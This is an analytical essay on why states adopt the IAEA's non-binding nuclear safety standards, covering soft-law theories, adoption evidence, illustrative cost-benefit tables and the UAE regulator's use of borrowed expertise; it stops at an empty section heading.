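# Why states voluntarily adopt non-binding international safety standards

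## The IAEA's non-binding safety standards and what adopting them means

A non-binding international standard is one that a state may follow, adapt or ignore without breaking the law. The international body that writes and publishes it is called the issuing agency. Lawyers call such standards soft law, a term for international norms, including codes of conduct, that create no legal obligation by themselves. Bank supervisors, food inspectors and the police units that trace laundered money all work with non-binding standards, as do nuclear regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has issued a growing body of them for nuclear regulators since the late 1950s.

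No state has to follow the IAEA's safety standards in its own nuclear activities, yet many write them into national law. A regulator short of experts may rely on standards that others have written. A government may want legitimacy, or a legal defence if something goes wrong. A reactor vendor or lender may insist on the standards, or foreign colleagues may come to inspect and compare practices. The relative importance of these reasons matters beyond nuclear power, because an international agency that issued safety standards for artificial intelligence would probably also depend on states choosing to adopt them.

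The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, with about 180 member states. It is best known for its inspectors, who check under binding agreements that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Article III.A.6 of its founding treaty, the Statute, also authorises the Agency to establish safety standards that protect health and reduce danger to life and property, but gives it no general power to impose them.

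### Three tiers, and who writes them

The IAEA's *Safety standards* page divides the standards into Safety Fundamentals, Safety Requirements and Safety Guides. The Fundamentals are now a single publication, the *Fundamental Safety Principles* of 2006, which sets out one overall objective (protecting people and the environment from harmful radiation) and ten principles for achieving it. The Requirements turn those principles into conditions that a government, a regulator or a plant operator must meet. Separate volumes cover the design of nuclear power plants, their operation, and the disposal of radioactive waste. The Guides recommend ways of meeting the Requirements and can be very specific, such as a recent one on water chemistry in water-cooled reactors.

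*The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), notes that Requirements use "shall" and Guides use "should". A regulator may replace the measures in a Guide with equivalent ones. "Shall" indicates what a country would have to do to meet the standard, but it has no legal force over a state that has not adopted the text.

Specialists from national regulators and the Agency's own staff do most of the drafting. Wolfram Tonhauser, who then headed the nuclear and treaty law section of the Agency's legal office, described the process in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009). Committees for nuclear, radiation, waste and transport safety prepared and reviewed the drafts, working in English and deciding by consensus. Lawyers took no part. Governments paid for their own members to attend. The Agency's leadership at first picked committee members for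 their technical competence, but later invited every member state to nominate someone, to win wider adherence to the standards. Interest was greatest in the transport committee, which had more than 120 members, while the others had about 35 each. A fifth committee, for emergency preparedness, has since been added.

The Commission on Safety Standards sits above the committees. It had 28 members in 2009, all chosen for technical competence. Once the Commission has endorsed a draft, the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body of member states, approves it if it belongs to the Fundamentals or Requirements. The Director General issues Guides on his own authority. The collection contains more than 200 standards and continues to change. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), the Agency published five Guides in the year to June 2025.

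Under the Statute, the standards bind the Agency's own operations and those it assists, such as technical cooperation projects. They do not bind states in their own activities, but a state may include them in its legislation or regulations at its own discretion, as Tonhauser put it.

A standard can nevertheless become binding law through another instrument. The main example is the Agency's regulations for transporting radioactive material. Tonhauser listed the texts that draw on them: the United Nations recommendations on dangerous goods, the rules of the international aviation and maritime organisations, the European agreements on road and rail freight, and an agreement among the Mercosur countries of South America. A government that joins the European road agreement therefore takes on the Agency's rules for packaging radioactive cargo. Transport is unusual in this respect because radioactive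 cargo, unlike a power station, crosses borders and needs one set of rules.

### Degrees of adoption

Adoption means a state's decision to give a standard effect at home, and it comes in several strengths.

The most thorough way to adopt the standards is to copy them into national rules. The Dutch authorities reviewed the Agency's Requirements and Guides for power reactors, amended them where Dutch conditions required it, and issued the result as national Nuclear Safety Rules. They then attached those rules to the operating licence of the country's one working nuclear power plant, at Borssele. This made the rules legally binding on the operator, even though the original text was voluntary.

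Citing an IAEA standard in national law is quicker than copying out its text, and it avoids transcription errors. United States regulations on hazardous cargo incorporate the Agency's transport regulations by reference. They name the document and the edition, and readers have to consult the Agency's publication to learn what it contains. This also ties the law to a particular edition, so US regulators have to update the citation when the Agency revises its text.

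British practice is looser. ONR's inspectors judge a plant's safety case against ONR's own rulebook, the *Safety Assessment Principles*. ONR used the Agency's standards as a benchmark when it revised the principles, and in its continuing review of the more detailed guides for inspectors. A regulator that works this way compares its own text with the international one and decides, point by point, whether a difference matters. The standards may have a large influence even if little of it shows in the wording. Western European regulators also drew on the Agency's standards when they set their shared safety reference levels, so some of the influence on any one country is indirect.

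A political commitment is weaker than any of these, because a state can make one without changing its national rules. The leading nuclear example is the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which covers sources that could do serious harm, including those in radiotherapy machines and industrial radiography equipment. Accidents with neglected sources prompted the Code. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, and four people died. States agreed a first version in 2000, then strengthened it after the attacks of September 2001 raised fears that someone might steal a source to build a dirty bomb. The Board approved the revised text in September 2003.

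The Code is non-binding. A state supports it by writing to the Director General that it endorses the Agency's efforts and, in the wording recorded in an IAEA document, "is working toward following the guidance". The Agency's General Conference, in which all members sit, described this procedure as exceptional and as having "no legal force".

States that send such a letter follow it up in very different ways. In the United States, Congress wrote the central parts of the Code into the Energy Policy Act of 2005 and directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue matching rules. The NRC first sent orders to its licensees and later replaced them with general regulations. Its *Treaties and Conventions* page lists the Code among instruments that place requirements on the US government, although strictly the Code, unlike the other entries, places none. The Philippines made the same commitment,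 but a single institute there was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear technology, according to *Expanding Access to Peaceful Uses*, an event report from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament. The Agency's Requirements call for a regulator independent of promoters, but the Philippines' letter of support for the Code did not oblige it to separate the two roles.

States can also adopt the standards only on paper, writing them into national rules without the staff, inspection or enforcement to apply them. The Agency's radiation standards call for anyone who operates a medical X-ray machine to hold some form of authorisation, and Indian rules required one too. But in 2012 India's Comptroller and Auditor General found that about nine in ten medical X-ray facilities had never registered with the regulator.

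Commitments can also fail earlier, before any law exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that assesses countries' nuclear security, counted 147 countries with a body to oversee radioactive sources. Only 76 had enacted and implemented a basic legal requirement to protect the sources from theft, about half as many as the 153 states that have by now sent letters supporting the Code. The comparison is rough, because some governments may keep their security rules out of public view and protection against theft is only one of the Code's subjects. Still, secrecy seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

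### How anyone knows who has adopted what

There appears to be no public count of how many states use each IAEA standard. For example, nobody outside the Agency can look up how many countries apply its requirements for reactor design, or how many have copied them and how many only consult them. The evidence comes in three forms, each produced for another purpose.

The IAEA's *Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS)* is the closest thing to a global measure of adoption. This database collects information on how closely each country's arrangements for radiation, transport and waste safety match the standards. National officials enter the data, a national coordinator endorses it, and an IAEA technical officer reviews it. The system mainly serves countries that receive technical assistance, and users can see only their own country's information, but the IAEA occasionally publishes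 totals. According to its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025), 88 of the 112 member states with a published profile had radiation safety regulatory infrastructure rated "satisfactory" or better against the standards, and 12 had improved their profiles over the year.

Nearly four in five pass, but the figure has limits. More than sixty member states have no published profile, and the total covers regulatory infrastructure for radiation safety, not the design or operation of power reactors. The officials who supply the data also have a stake in the result. The IAEA's *Workshop for Radiation Safety Information Management System Coordinators* (2026) explains that the Agency consults the data before approving projects and clearing radiation sources for purchase. The technical officer's review limits how much a country can exaggerate, but it covers only what the country chose to enter.

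Mission reports give more direct evidence of how regulators work in practice. At a government's invitation, a team of foreign experts visits the national regulator and compares its work with the standards. A team of 24 experts spent 12 days in China in July 2025 and found significant progress in regulation, but warned that the regulator's staffing had to keep up with a fast-growing industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*. Reading Chinese statutes would not have revealed this. The IAEA reports that its review missions repeatedly find regulators without enough independence, too few competent staff, and missing regulations. The first two are the usual signs that a country has adopted the standards only on paper. But the missions reach few countries each year. The Agency carried out four full regulatory reviews and three follow-up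 visits in 2024, and a country that expects an embarrassing result can decline to invite a mission.

Commitment letters are the easiest evidence to count, and the IAEA publishes a list of the states that have sent them, but they record an intention. At the end of 2024, the IAEA recorded 153 states committed to the Code, 139 to the supplementary guidance on importing and exporting sources, and 74 to the supplementary guidance on managing sources that are no longer in use. The last figure is lower partly because that guidance dates only from 2017. Cost may also play a part, because disused sources need storage or disposal sites, which are expensive.

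The way the standards are drafted also complicates all three kinds of evidence. The drafters come largely from national regulators, and those from countries with long nuclear experience draw on their existing rules. If British or French regulations match a Requirement, the Requirement may have followed British or French practice. A match is therefore weak evidence that the standard changed anything. Better evidence comes from states that had few rules before they adopted the standards, or that altered the rules they had.

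### Tonhauser's comparison of the Code and the Convention

In his 2009 paper, Tonhauser argued that states take up non-binding instruments readily, sometimes more readily than treaties. He reported that 94 states had made a political commitment to the Code of Conduct since 2003. In the same period, only 10 had agreed to be bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and 47 had joined the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material.

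The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the main binding treaty on the safety of civilian nuclear power plants. States negotiated it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and adopted it in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. Extracts in the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) show that each party must take legislative and regulatory measures to carry out its obligations, attend to the safety of its existing plants, and report on what it has done. Other parties then question those reports at periodic review meetings. The Convention commits parties in its preamble to fundamental safety principles but leaves the Agency's detailed standards as non-binding guidance.

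Comparing 94 with 10 is misleading because of the starting date. In September 2003 the revised Code was new and every state still had to decide on it, whereas the Convention had been open for nine years and most governments with a reason to join had done so years before. According to the joining dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 55 parties (54 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community) had already joined when the Board approved the Code. Only eight more joined between then and Tonhauser's paper of March 2009, slightly fewer than his ten.

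It is fairer to compare the two instruments over the same length of time after each opened. The Code received 94 commitments in its first five and a half years. The Convention gained 53 parties in its first five and a half years, from September 1994 to March 2000.

| | Code of Conduct (non-binding) | Convention on Nuclear Safety (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Open to states from | September 2003 | September 1994 |
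| Total after five and a half years | 94 | 53 |
| Joined between September 2003 and March 2009 | 94 | 8 |
| Total in March 2009 | 94 | 63 |
| Latest total | 153 (August 2025) | 98 (April 2026) |

The Code still comes out ahead, but by less than two to one rather than more than nine to one. The IAEA counted 137 commitments to the Code in 2019, and its page on the Code now lists 153. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) lists 98 parties to the treaty, 97 of them states. Since Tonhauser wrote, the Code's total has risen by about 63 per cent and the Convention's by about 56 per cent, which suggests that states are not avoiding the binding instrument.

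Much of the remaining difference comes from subject matter. Almost every country has a reason to support the Code, because its hospitals or factories use radioactive sources. Few countries have nuclear power plants. The IAEA (2025) counted operating power reactors in 31 member states at the end of 2024, and all of them except Iran, which has a plant at Bushehr, belong to the Convention. A larger share of the states with relevant facilities has therefore joined the binding treaty than has supported the voluntary Code. About sixty other parties to the Convention have no nuclear power plants, so its duties require little of them.

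Ratifying a treaty also demands more of a state than writing to the Director General. A single ministry can send the letter, which commits the state to making an effort. Ratification often needs a vote in parliament, and it requires the state to report every few years. Tonhauser's figures fit the view that states accept a text sooner when accepting it requires less of them. They cannot show that states do more to follow a non-binding text once they have accepted it, because the figures cover only signatures.

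States do not always comply with binding rules either. Thirteen of the Convention's 98 parties filed no national report for the review meeting of April 2026, although the treaty requires one. None of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant. Mali and Lebanon, both parties since 1996, neither reported nor attended.

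## Adoption as a choice: costs, benefits and rival explanations

States make two decisions about a non-binding standard. First they agree to give it no legal force, and later each state decides whether to apply it at home. A government can have good reasons for keeping a standard non-binding and still see no reason to follow it, so the two decisions need separate explanations.

### Why states write rules that bind nobody

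States often choose non-binding agreements over treaties, which is puzzling. No court or police force can compel a state to keep an international promise, so one would expect governments to make the strongest promises they can. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, remark that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign a legally unenforceable agreement with its major suppliers, whereas states sign such agreements routinely. They offer four explanations, each for a different part of the practice.

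The simplest explanation is coordination. Sometimes every state gains from following the same rule and none gains by departing from it. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, for example, 27 states use common procedures to inspect ships in their ports. An informal text is enough in such cases, and mid-level officials can agree on one without the delays of treaty-making. Guzman and Meyer consider this the least important of their explanations, because a treaty would work equally well.

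Loss avoidance theory holds that states may choose non-binding texts to limit the losses that violations cause. When a company breaches a contract, the other side receives the damages it pays, but when a state breaches a treaty, it loses reputation or suffers retaliation and nobody receives what it loses. A treaty therefore deters more violations than an informal text, but each violation that still occurs destroys more value. Let p be the chance that making a rule binding would turn a violation into compliance, and G the joint gain when it does. Let q be the chance that a state would violate the rule in either form, and D the extra loss when the rule is a treaty. States should then prefer the non-binding text when qD is greater than pG. In nuclear safety q may be high, because a regulator without inspectors will fall short whether or not the rule is binding.

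The delegation theory applies when states doubt both that current rules will remain suitable and that they could renegotiate them, and when other states are likely to follow one state or a small group. If the rules are non-binding, a leading state can depart from them openly with modest consequences, and the others can follow if they think the change sensible. Guzman and Meyer's example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 states with non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports. The guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India, but the United States negotiated a deal with India in 2005 and 2006, and the group accepted it in September 2008.

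In *Soft Law*, Shelton (2008) claims that soft law is formally easier to amend, particularly on technical matters that need frequent revision. Guzman and Meyer reject this common claim. The IAEA's practice gives Shelton some support, because the Director General issues Guides on his own authority, and governments would probably be less willing to allow this if Guides were binding.

The last theory, which Guzman and Meyer call international common law, fits the IAEA best. States that want detailed rules often cannot persuade everyone to accept them, so they settle for a vague treaty and leave an international court or organisation to spell out its meaning in non-binding texts. Those texts then shape what other governments expect of every party to the treaty, including parties that never agreed to the details. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, contains general duties, and the IAEA's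 standards describe in detail what a careful state would do. States lose some control over what the institution writes, but at the IAEA they have limited that loss by nominating the committee members who draft the standards.

Shelton adds that a government under public pressure can support a non-binding text to show that it is responding, knowing that the text obliges it to do very little.

### What Shelton's comparison found

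Dinah Shelton, an American law professor, directed a three-year study of whether states comply with non-binding international texts. *Commitment and Compliance* (Shelton, 2000) names four factors that the study's leaders expected to affect compliance: the institutional setting, regional diversity, the type of obligation, and how specific the obligation was. The fifteen cases came from human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance, and included the IAEA's nuclear safety measures.

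*Commitment and Compliance* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons 1999) records preliminary findings on compliance with non-binding texts, which Shelton presented at the Carnegie Endowment. Nearly all the texts supplemented a treaty in some way, and that link tended to improve compliance. Specific obligations worked better than vague ones. For example, states largely obeyed the precise United Nations resolutions against driftnet fishing. Monitoring, leadership and financial incentives also helped. Compliance was weaker for rules that intruded on domestic regulation, governed private actors, or required states to do something rather than refrain from it.

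These findings give no clear prediction for nuclear safety. The IAEA's standards are specific, they accompany a treaty, and review missions provide some monitoring. But they also intrude on domestic regulation, govern plant operators who may be private companies, and require a great deal of positive action. The study cannot show which features matter most, because it drew about fifteen factors from fifteen cases.

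### Four routes by which policies spread

Political scientists have studied each state's domestic decision to adopt a standard as part of a wider question about why countries adopt similar policies at similar times. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguished four ways policies spread: learning, emulation (imitation), competition and coercion. They contrasted these with the possibility that governments decide independently. For example, several countries might adopt reactor standards in the same decade simply because each was building its first reactor.

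A government learns when other countries' experience changes its beliefs about what works. In the strict version, officials weigh all the evidence and update their estimates with each new result. In practice, they tend to look at a few conspicuous successes or at neighbours they already talk to. Emulation requires no such evidence, because governments copy what experts or admired peers regard as proper, sometimes before they can implement it. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang that found something close to paper adoption. Many countries ratified treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending rose only in the developed ones.

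Competition leads a country to change its rules when a rival for the same investors or export markets has changed its own, because the country fears losing business. Coercion requires a stronger party to change the costs and benefits facing a weaker one through force, money or control of information.

The four proposed drivers of adoption, meaning causes that make a state more likely to adopt a standard it could ignore, match these routes only roughly:

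- Borrowed expertise is mostly learning, but an unusual form of it. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for a new regulator to compare safety records with and without a given standard, so it has to trust the people who wrote the text. That trust brings it close to emulation.
- Legitimacy is emulation. Legal protection has no obvious place among the four routes, and Guzman and Meyer's common law theory explains it better: a government follows the non-binding text because others may use it to judge whether the government has met a binding duty.
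- Demands from vendors and lenders are coercion if a loan or sale depends on adoption and the buyer would otherwise refuse. If a country adopts a standard unprompted, to look more attractive than its rivals, that is competition.
- Peer review combines learning from visiting experts with concern for their good opinion. *What's Your Sign?*, a law journal article on compliance, argues that growing contact among the world's regulators has reinforced the norms of their networks.

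### A condition for adoption, with invented numbers

The drivers can operate together, and a simple condition shows how they combine. A state adopts a standard when

E + P + M + R > C + F

On the left, E is what the state saves by borrowing expertise, P is legal and political protection, M is access to markets or credit, and R is reputation, including the state's standing among the foreign regulators who review it. On the right, C is the cost of compliance and F is the value of the freedom the state gives up. Each term counts only what adoption changes. If a regulator would have hired fifty inspectors anyway, C excludes their salaries.

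The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. One column describes a small "embarking country", the IAEA's term for a state planning or building its first nuclear power plant. The other describes a large country with a long-established regulator.

| | Small embarking country | Large established regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise saved (E) | 25 | 2 |
| Protection (P) | 5 | 8 |
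| Market or credit access (M) | 40 | 2 |
| Reputation (R) | 5 | 12 |
| Cost of compliance (C) | 50 | 8 |
| Lost freedom (F) | 5 | 13 |
| **Net benefit** | **+20** | **+3** |
| Net benefit without E | −5 | +1 |
| Net benefit without P | +15 | −5 |
| Net benefit without M | −20 | +1 |
| Net benefit without R | +15 | −9 |

Both countries adopt the standard, but for almost opposite reasons. The embarking country would abandon it if it lost either the expertise or the credit, but not if it lost the protection or the reputation. The reverse is true of the established regulator, which would hardly be affected by losing the expertise or the credit. There may therefore be no useful answer to the question of which driver matters most in general.

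The large country can also benchmark its own rules against the standards, as Britain does, instead of copying them, though the table omits this option. If benchmarking cut its loss of freedom from 13 to 5, its net benefit would rise to 11, and it would adopt even without the legal protection. This may be why experienced regulators prefer to benchmark.

The embarking country may be tempted by paper adoption, which means passing the rules without enforcing them. Suppose it can pass the rules for 10 and skip the inspectors, and a lender who reads only the statute still provides the credit. Its net benefit is then 60, three times what it gets from applying the standard properly. Now suppose someone checks, and a country caught with unenforced rules loses both the credit and the reputation. Paper adoption is then worth 15 and real adoption 20. In this example, the country adopts the standard whether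 or not anyone checks, but it has reason to apply it properly only if someone does.

Comparing total benefits with total costs simplifies how states decide. A ministry may receive the benefits while a plant operator pays the costs, and the benefits overlap, since a vendor often supplies expertise along with the reactor. The comparison is still useful because it shows that even a strong driver of adoption makes no difference if the other benefits already exceed the costs.

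### The objection from shallow standards

If C and F are close to zero, states will adopt a standard for almost any benefit, and adopting it will change almost nothing. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses this point to make the best-known objection to optimism about international rules. It responds to scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally comply with treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. The Chayeses concluded that non-compliance usually comes from unclear rules or lack of capacity, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions.

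Downs and colleagues replied that a high rate of compliance may show only that the rules are easy, because governments choose which rules to write and tend to choose ones they can keep. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has harmed the music. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district without cuts, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

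Downs and colleagues defined the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model of two countries cutting tariffs shows why depth matters. Without an agreement, each country would charge 100 per cent. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 per cent survives if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. With the values chosen for the model, even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

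The tariff model fits nuclear safety poorly. A country that secretly raises its tariffs gains at its partner's expense, whereas one that neglects its reactors saves money but endangers its own people first. It therefore has less to gain from cheating, and rules could be demanding without heavy punishment behind them. The selection argument is harder to dismiss, because many of the regulators who help draft the IAEA's standards already have similar rules and can comply with little effort.

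How much the standards demand of a state depends on where it starts. A text that British or French inspectors find familiar may require a country with no nuclear law to create an independent regulator and train its staff. An average rate of adoption conceals this difference. Countries with a satisfactory radiation safety profile might have reached that level without the Agency, so the dozen countries that improved their profiles during 2024 are better evidence of its influence.

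Shelton sees some evidence that states comply less with non-binding texts, but she argues that these texts are likely to be more ambitious than a treaty on the same subject would have been, so their overall effect could be larger despite more violations. This is plausible, but it depends on a comparison with hypothetical treaties.

Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, argues that a rule can improve a state's conduct even when the state breaks it. Compliance means that conduct meets the standard, while effectiveness means that the rule changed the conduct. Meyer accepts that states can also comply with a rule that has had no effect on them. Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that measured emission cuts from 1990, after the collapse of the Soviet economy had already reduced its emissions enormously. Other governments join an agreement expecting to fall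 short, because they want the assistance that comes with membership or want to put pressure on their successors. They may break the rules for years while behaving better than they would have otherwise. Meyer also notes that states sometimes depart from a rule to argue about what it should mean, which is a way of taking it seriously.

In India, the auditors' count of unregistered X-ray facilities shows that compliance with the rule was dismal, but not how the rule affected safety. To learn that, one would need to know how many registered facilities would have been just as safe without the rule, and whether any unregistered ones became more careful because it existed.

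Standards can also influence states that never adopt them. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, points out that countries outside a treaty may absorb its norms, so comparing members with non-members can underestimate the treaty's effect. The same could happen in nuclear safety, where a country can absorb some IAEA standards by following the Western European reference levels, without consulting the IAEA's own publications. Simmons also warns that statistical corrections for the fact that states choose their own commitments are highly imperfect.

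Neither Meyer's possibilities nor high compliance proves influence. But Meyer's possibilities do show that Downs and colleagues' objection applies to bad compliance records as well as good ones, because both are equally hard to interpret without an estimate of what a state would have done anyway.

### Evidence that separates the drivers

Governments usually give several reasons for adopting a standard, starting with the most respectable. A minister is more likely to mention international best practice than the terms of a bank loan. States' actions and their timing are therefore better evidence of why they adopt standards than the reasons they give, and each driver implies a different pattern of behaviour.

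| Driver | Pattern to expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed expertise | Regulators with few experts copy most, and adapt more as their staff grows | Well-staffed regulators copy just as much |
| Legitimacy and legal protection | Adoption follows an accident, lawsuit or new legal duty | Exposure to claims rises and rules stay the same |
| Vendors and lenders | Adoption comes shortly before a contract or loan | States that pay for and build their own plants adopt equally often |
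| Peer review | Rules change between the invitation and the follow-up visit, on the points reviewers raise | Unreviewed states make the same changes at the same time |

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect but also the most easily misread. A country that signs a reactor contract needs expertise and money in the same year, so either need could explain adoption that year equally well. A major accident can also lead many governments to revise their rules at once, even if none of them influenced the others.

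Variation between states helps to separate the rival explanations. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Elkins, Guzman and Simmons of bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign when their closest competitors for trade and investment had signed, which is consistent with competition. Signatures also rose in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with incoming investment, which suggests learning. Shared language, region and colonial history made no difference, which counts against emulation. Countries borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also signed more often, but the reason is unclear. The IMF may have pressed them, or a country short of money may have wanted both the loan and the investors.

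The most informative cases are those in which one driver is absent. The Dutch authorities attached the Agency's standards to the licence of a plant that was already running, so no vendor or lender was withholding a reactor until they adopted them. Conditions on a sale or loan are therefore not necessary for adoption. This one case cannot show that such conditions are unimportant elsewhere. Testing that would require comparing countries starting nuclear power programmes that paid for their own plants with similar countries that borrowed.

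### When adoption stops being voluntary

Conditionality means making a loan, sale, assistance or market access depend on following a standard. The state is still legally free to refuse, but that freedom may be of little practical use to a country that cannot build anything without the loan.

Simmons and colleagues define coercion broadly, to include manipulating economic costs and benefits when the weaker state would otherwise have resisted. It is often hard to tell whether a state would have resisted. They cite research suggesting that some governments take IMF loans because they want the conditions, which help them push reforms past opponents at home. A nuclear regulator might similarly welcome a lender that insists on the regulator's independence from the energy ministry.

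A more practical test is to compare the state's position if it refuses with its position before anyone made a demand. For the embarking country in the table, adoption costs 55 and brings benefits worth 35, not counting any credit. If a lender offers new credit worth 40 on condition that the country adopts the standard, the country ends up 20 better off by accepting and no worse off by refusing. If it already has the credit and the lender threatens to withdraw it, adopting leaves the country 20 worse off than before and refusing leaves it 40 worse off. The country adopts in both cases, but only the offer improves its position, and it is hard to call its response to the threat voluntary.

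Whether a state has a real choice also depends on its alternatives. It can refuse one lender's condition if others will lend without it, but has no real choice if every lender applies the same condition. A state's options can also narrow without any threat. Simmons and colleagues cite Lloyd Gruber's argument that the free trade area between the United States and Canada changed Mexico's situation so much that it had little choice but to liberalise too. If every reactor vendor designed to the IAEA's standards, a buyer would be in a similar position even though nobody had pressured it.

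The Agency relies partly on conditions, since it checks a country's safety profile before approving assistance. A government that can do without the help is free to decide whether to adopt the standards, but a health ministry that needs a radiotherapy source and has no other supplier has much less choice, like a borrower with only one lender.

The kind of pressure that leads a government to adopt a standard probably also affects how well it implements it. A government that adopts a standard because it lacks expertise has a reason to make the rules work. One that adopts to avoid a loss needs only to satisfy whoever is threatening it, and unless someone inspects, it will be tempted to adopt the rules only on paper.

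## Borrowed expertise for regulators with little capacity

A regulator needs rules before it can license a nuclear power plant or inspect a hospital's radiotherapy machine. Writing those rules takes reactor engineers, radiation physicists and specialist lawyers, and a new regulator has few or none. It can instead use the IAEA's standards, which are free and which such experts have already drafted and debated.

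### From IAEA text to national rule

A state usually starts by passing a law that creates the regulator and lets it issue regulations. The regulator lists the regulations it will need, uses the matching IAEA Requirements as a first draft of each, rewrites them to fit national law, consults ministries and licence holders, and issues the result. In one of its Safety Guides, the IAEA advises states starting a nuclear programme to consider adapting its own standards, other countries' regulations or a mixture of the two.

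Agency staff help at most of these stages. According to the IAEA, its lawyers advised 13 states on draft or existing nuclear laws in the year to June 2025, through written comments and ten review meetings. A course in Vienna taught nuclear law, with an emphasis on legislative drafting, to 64 people from 59 states. Officials writing radiation safety rules can attend a school where specialists help them produce regulations that match the standards. The Agency also supplies software for managing regulatory work, such as keeping a register of radiation sources, and by September 2024 it had received more than 40 official requests for help with the latest version.

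Uneven translation from the English originals limits how much regulators can get from the text alone. In the year to June 2025, the Agency worked on Chinese versions of 30 Safety Guides but French versions of only three, although many African regulators work in French.

International standards probably save a regulator the most work by providing numerical limits that would otherwise take research to set. For example, a regulator has to decide how weakly radioactive a material must be before a plant can throw it away as ordinary rubbish. The limit differs for each radioactive substance and depends on models of how people might come into contact with it. One IAEA Guide lists these limits in tables, which a regulator can cite in a single line. National lawyers still have to work out which official may impose a fine, who hears an appeal and which ministry takes charge in an emergency, because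 international standards cannot settle those questions.

### The United Arab Emirates

The best evidence on staffing and time comes from the United Arab Emirates, which went from a policy paper to a construction licence in just over four years. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) gives the fullest account of the early period.

Work on the policy began in 2006 and included 11 months of consultation with domestic bodies, countries that might supply reactors, and the IAEA. The government published the policy in April 2008, promising to conform to IAEA standards and giving up any plan to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. In September 2009 a federal law created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), which took over the work of five radiation regulators. The law requires FANR to consider international standards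 such as the IAEA's when it writes regulations but allows it to depart from them, so this obligation is weaker than the policy's promise to conform.

Three months later the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) chose a team led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah. The first was due to supply electricity in 2017, so FANR had to hire staff, write rules and assess a reactor design at the same time.

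By December 2011, 27 months after the law, FANR had issued 13 regulations and five guides and was working on 18 more documents. Under its procedures, staff were to begin each draft with the relevant IAEA standards. FANR adopted the IAEA's transport regulations as its own and based its radiation rules for hospitals and industry largely on the IAEA's newest text. Consultants helped extensively with the rules for nuclear power. FANR also drew on US sources for technical detail, and its guide on reactor design criteria cites NRC documents. Choosing a Korean reactor made this easier because Korean rules resemble American ones.

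The UAE's Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) had 128 staff in September 2011, of whom 27 worked on nuclear safety. Just over half the staff were Emirati, but most of the Emiratis held entry-level posts, and FANR relied on foreign specialists for experience. Its director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation applied in December 2010 for a licence to build the first two reactors. *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE* (Viktorsson 2012), a presentation by the deputy director general of FANR, the Emirati nuclear regulator, put the main safety report at 9,000 pages. FANR sorted the report's sections into two groups. The first, about 60 per cent of the sections, covered parts of the design that matched a plant already assessed by the Korean regulator,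 the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, which had applied requirements consistent with FANR's and explained its reasoning. FANR staff examined the Korean evaluation of these sections and took responsibility for it. They reviewed the other sections independently, including those on new technology and on local conditions such as sandstorms and warm seawater.

FANR also hired three groups of technical consultants from the United States and Europe. Their contracts covered about 18 person-years, half of the roughly 36 needed for the whole review. The review took nearly 19 months, ending when FANR's board approved the licence in July 2012, so it needed the equivalent of about 23 people working full time. Without the consultants, it would have occupied most of the nuclear safety department, and without the Korean evaluations it would have needed still more people. More than 60 FANR staff took part,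 according to the IAEA's *United Arab Emirates* (2022), so most of them must have worked on it part-time.

| Task | Where the expertise came from | What FANR still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing regulations | IAEA standards and consultants | Fit the text to Emirati law and fill gaps |
| Writing detailed guides | IAEA and NRC documents | Understand the originals and follow later changes |
| Reviewing the standard Korean design | KINS's evaluations | Check them and take responsibility |
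| Reviewing the site and local design changes | FANR's own specialists and consultants | Direct the consultants and make the decisions |
| Inspecting factories and the site | FANR inspectors, with consultants and KINS staff | Recruit and qualify more inspectors |

The reliable figures in this case measure help from paid consultants and a foreign regulator. The contribution of the IAEA's texts is harder to isolate, because American and Korean models also helped FANR issue rules quickly.

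### What the 2011 review found

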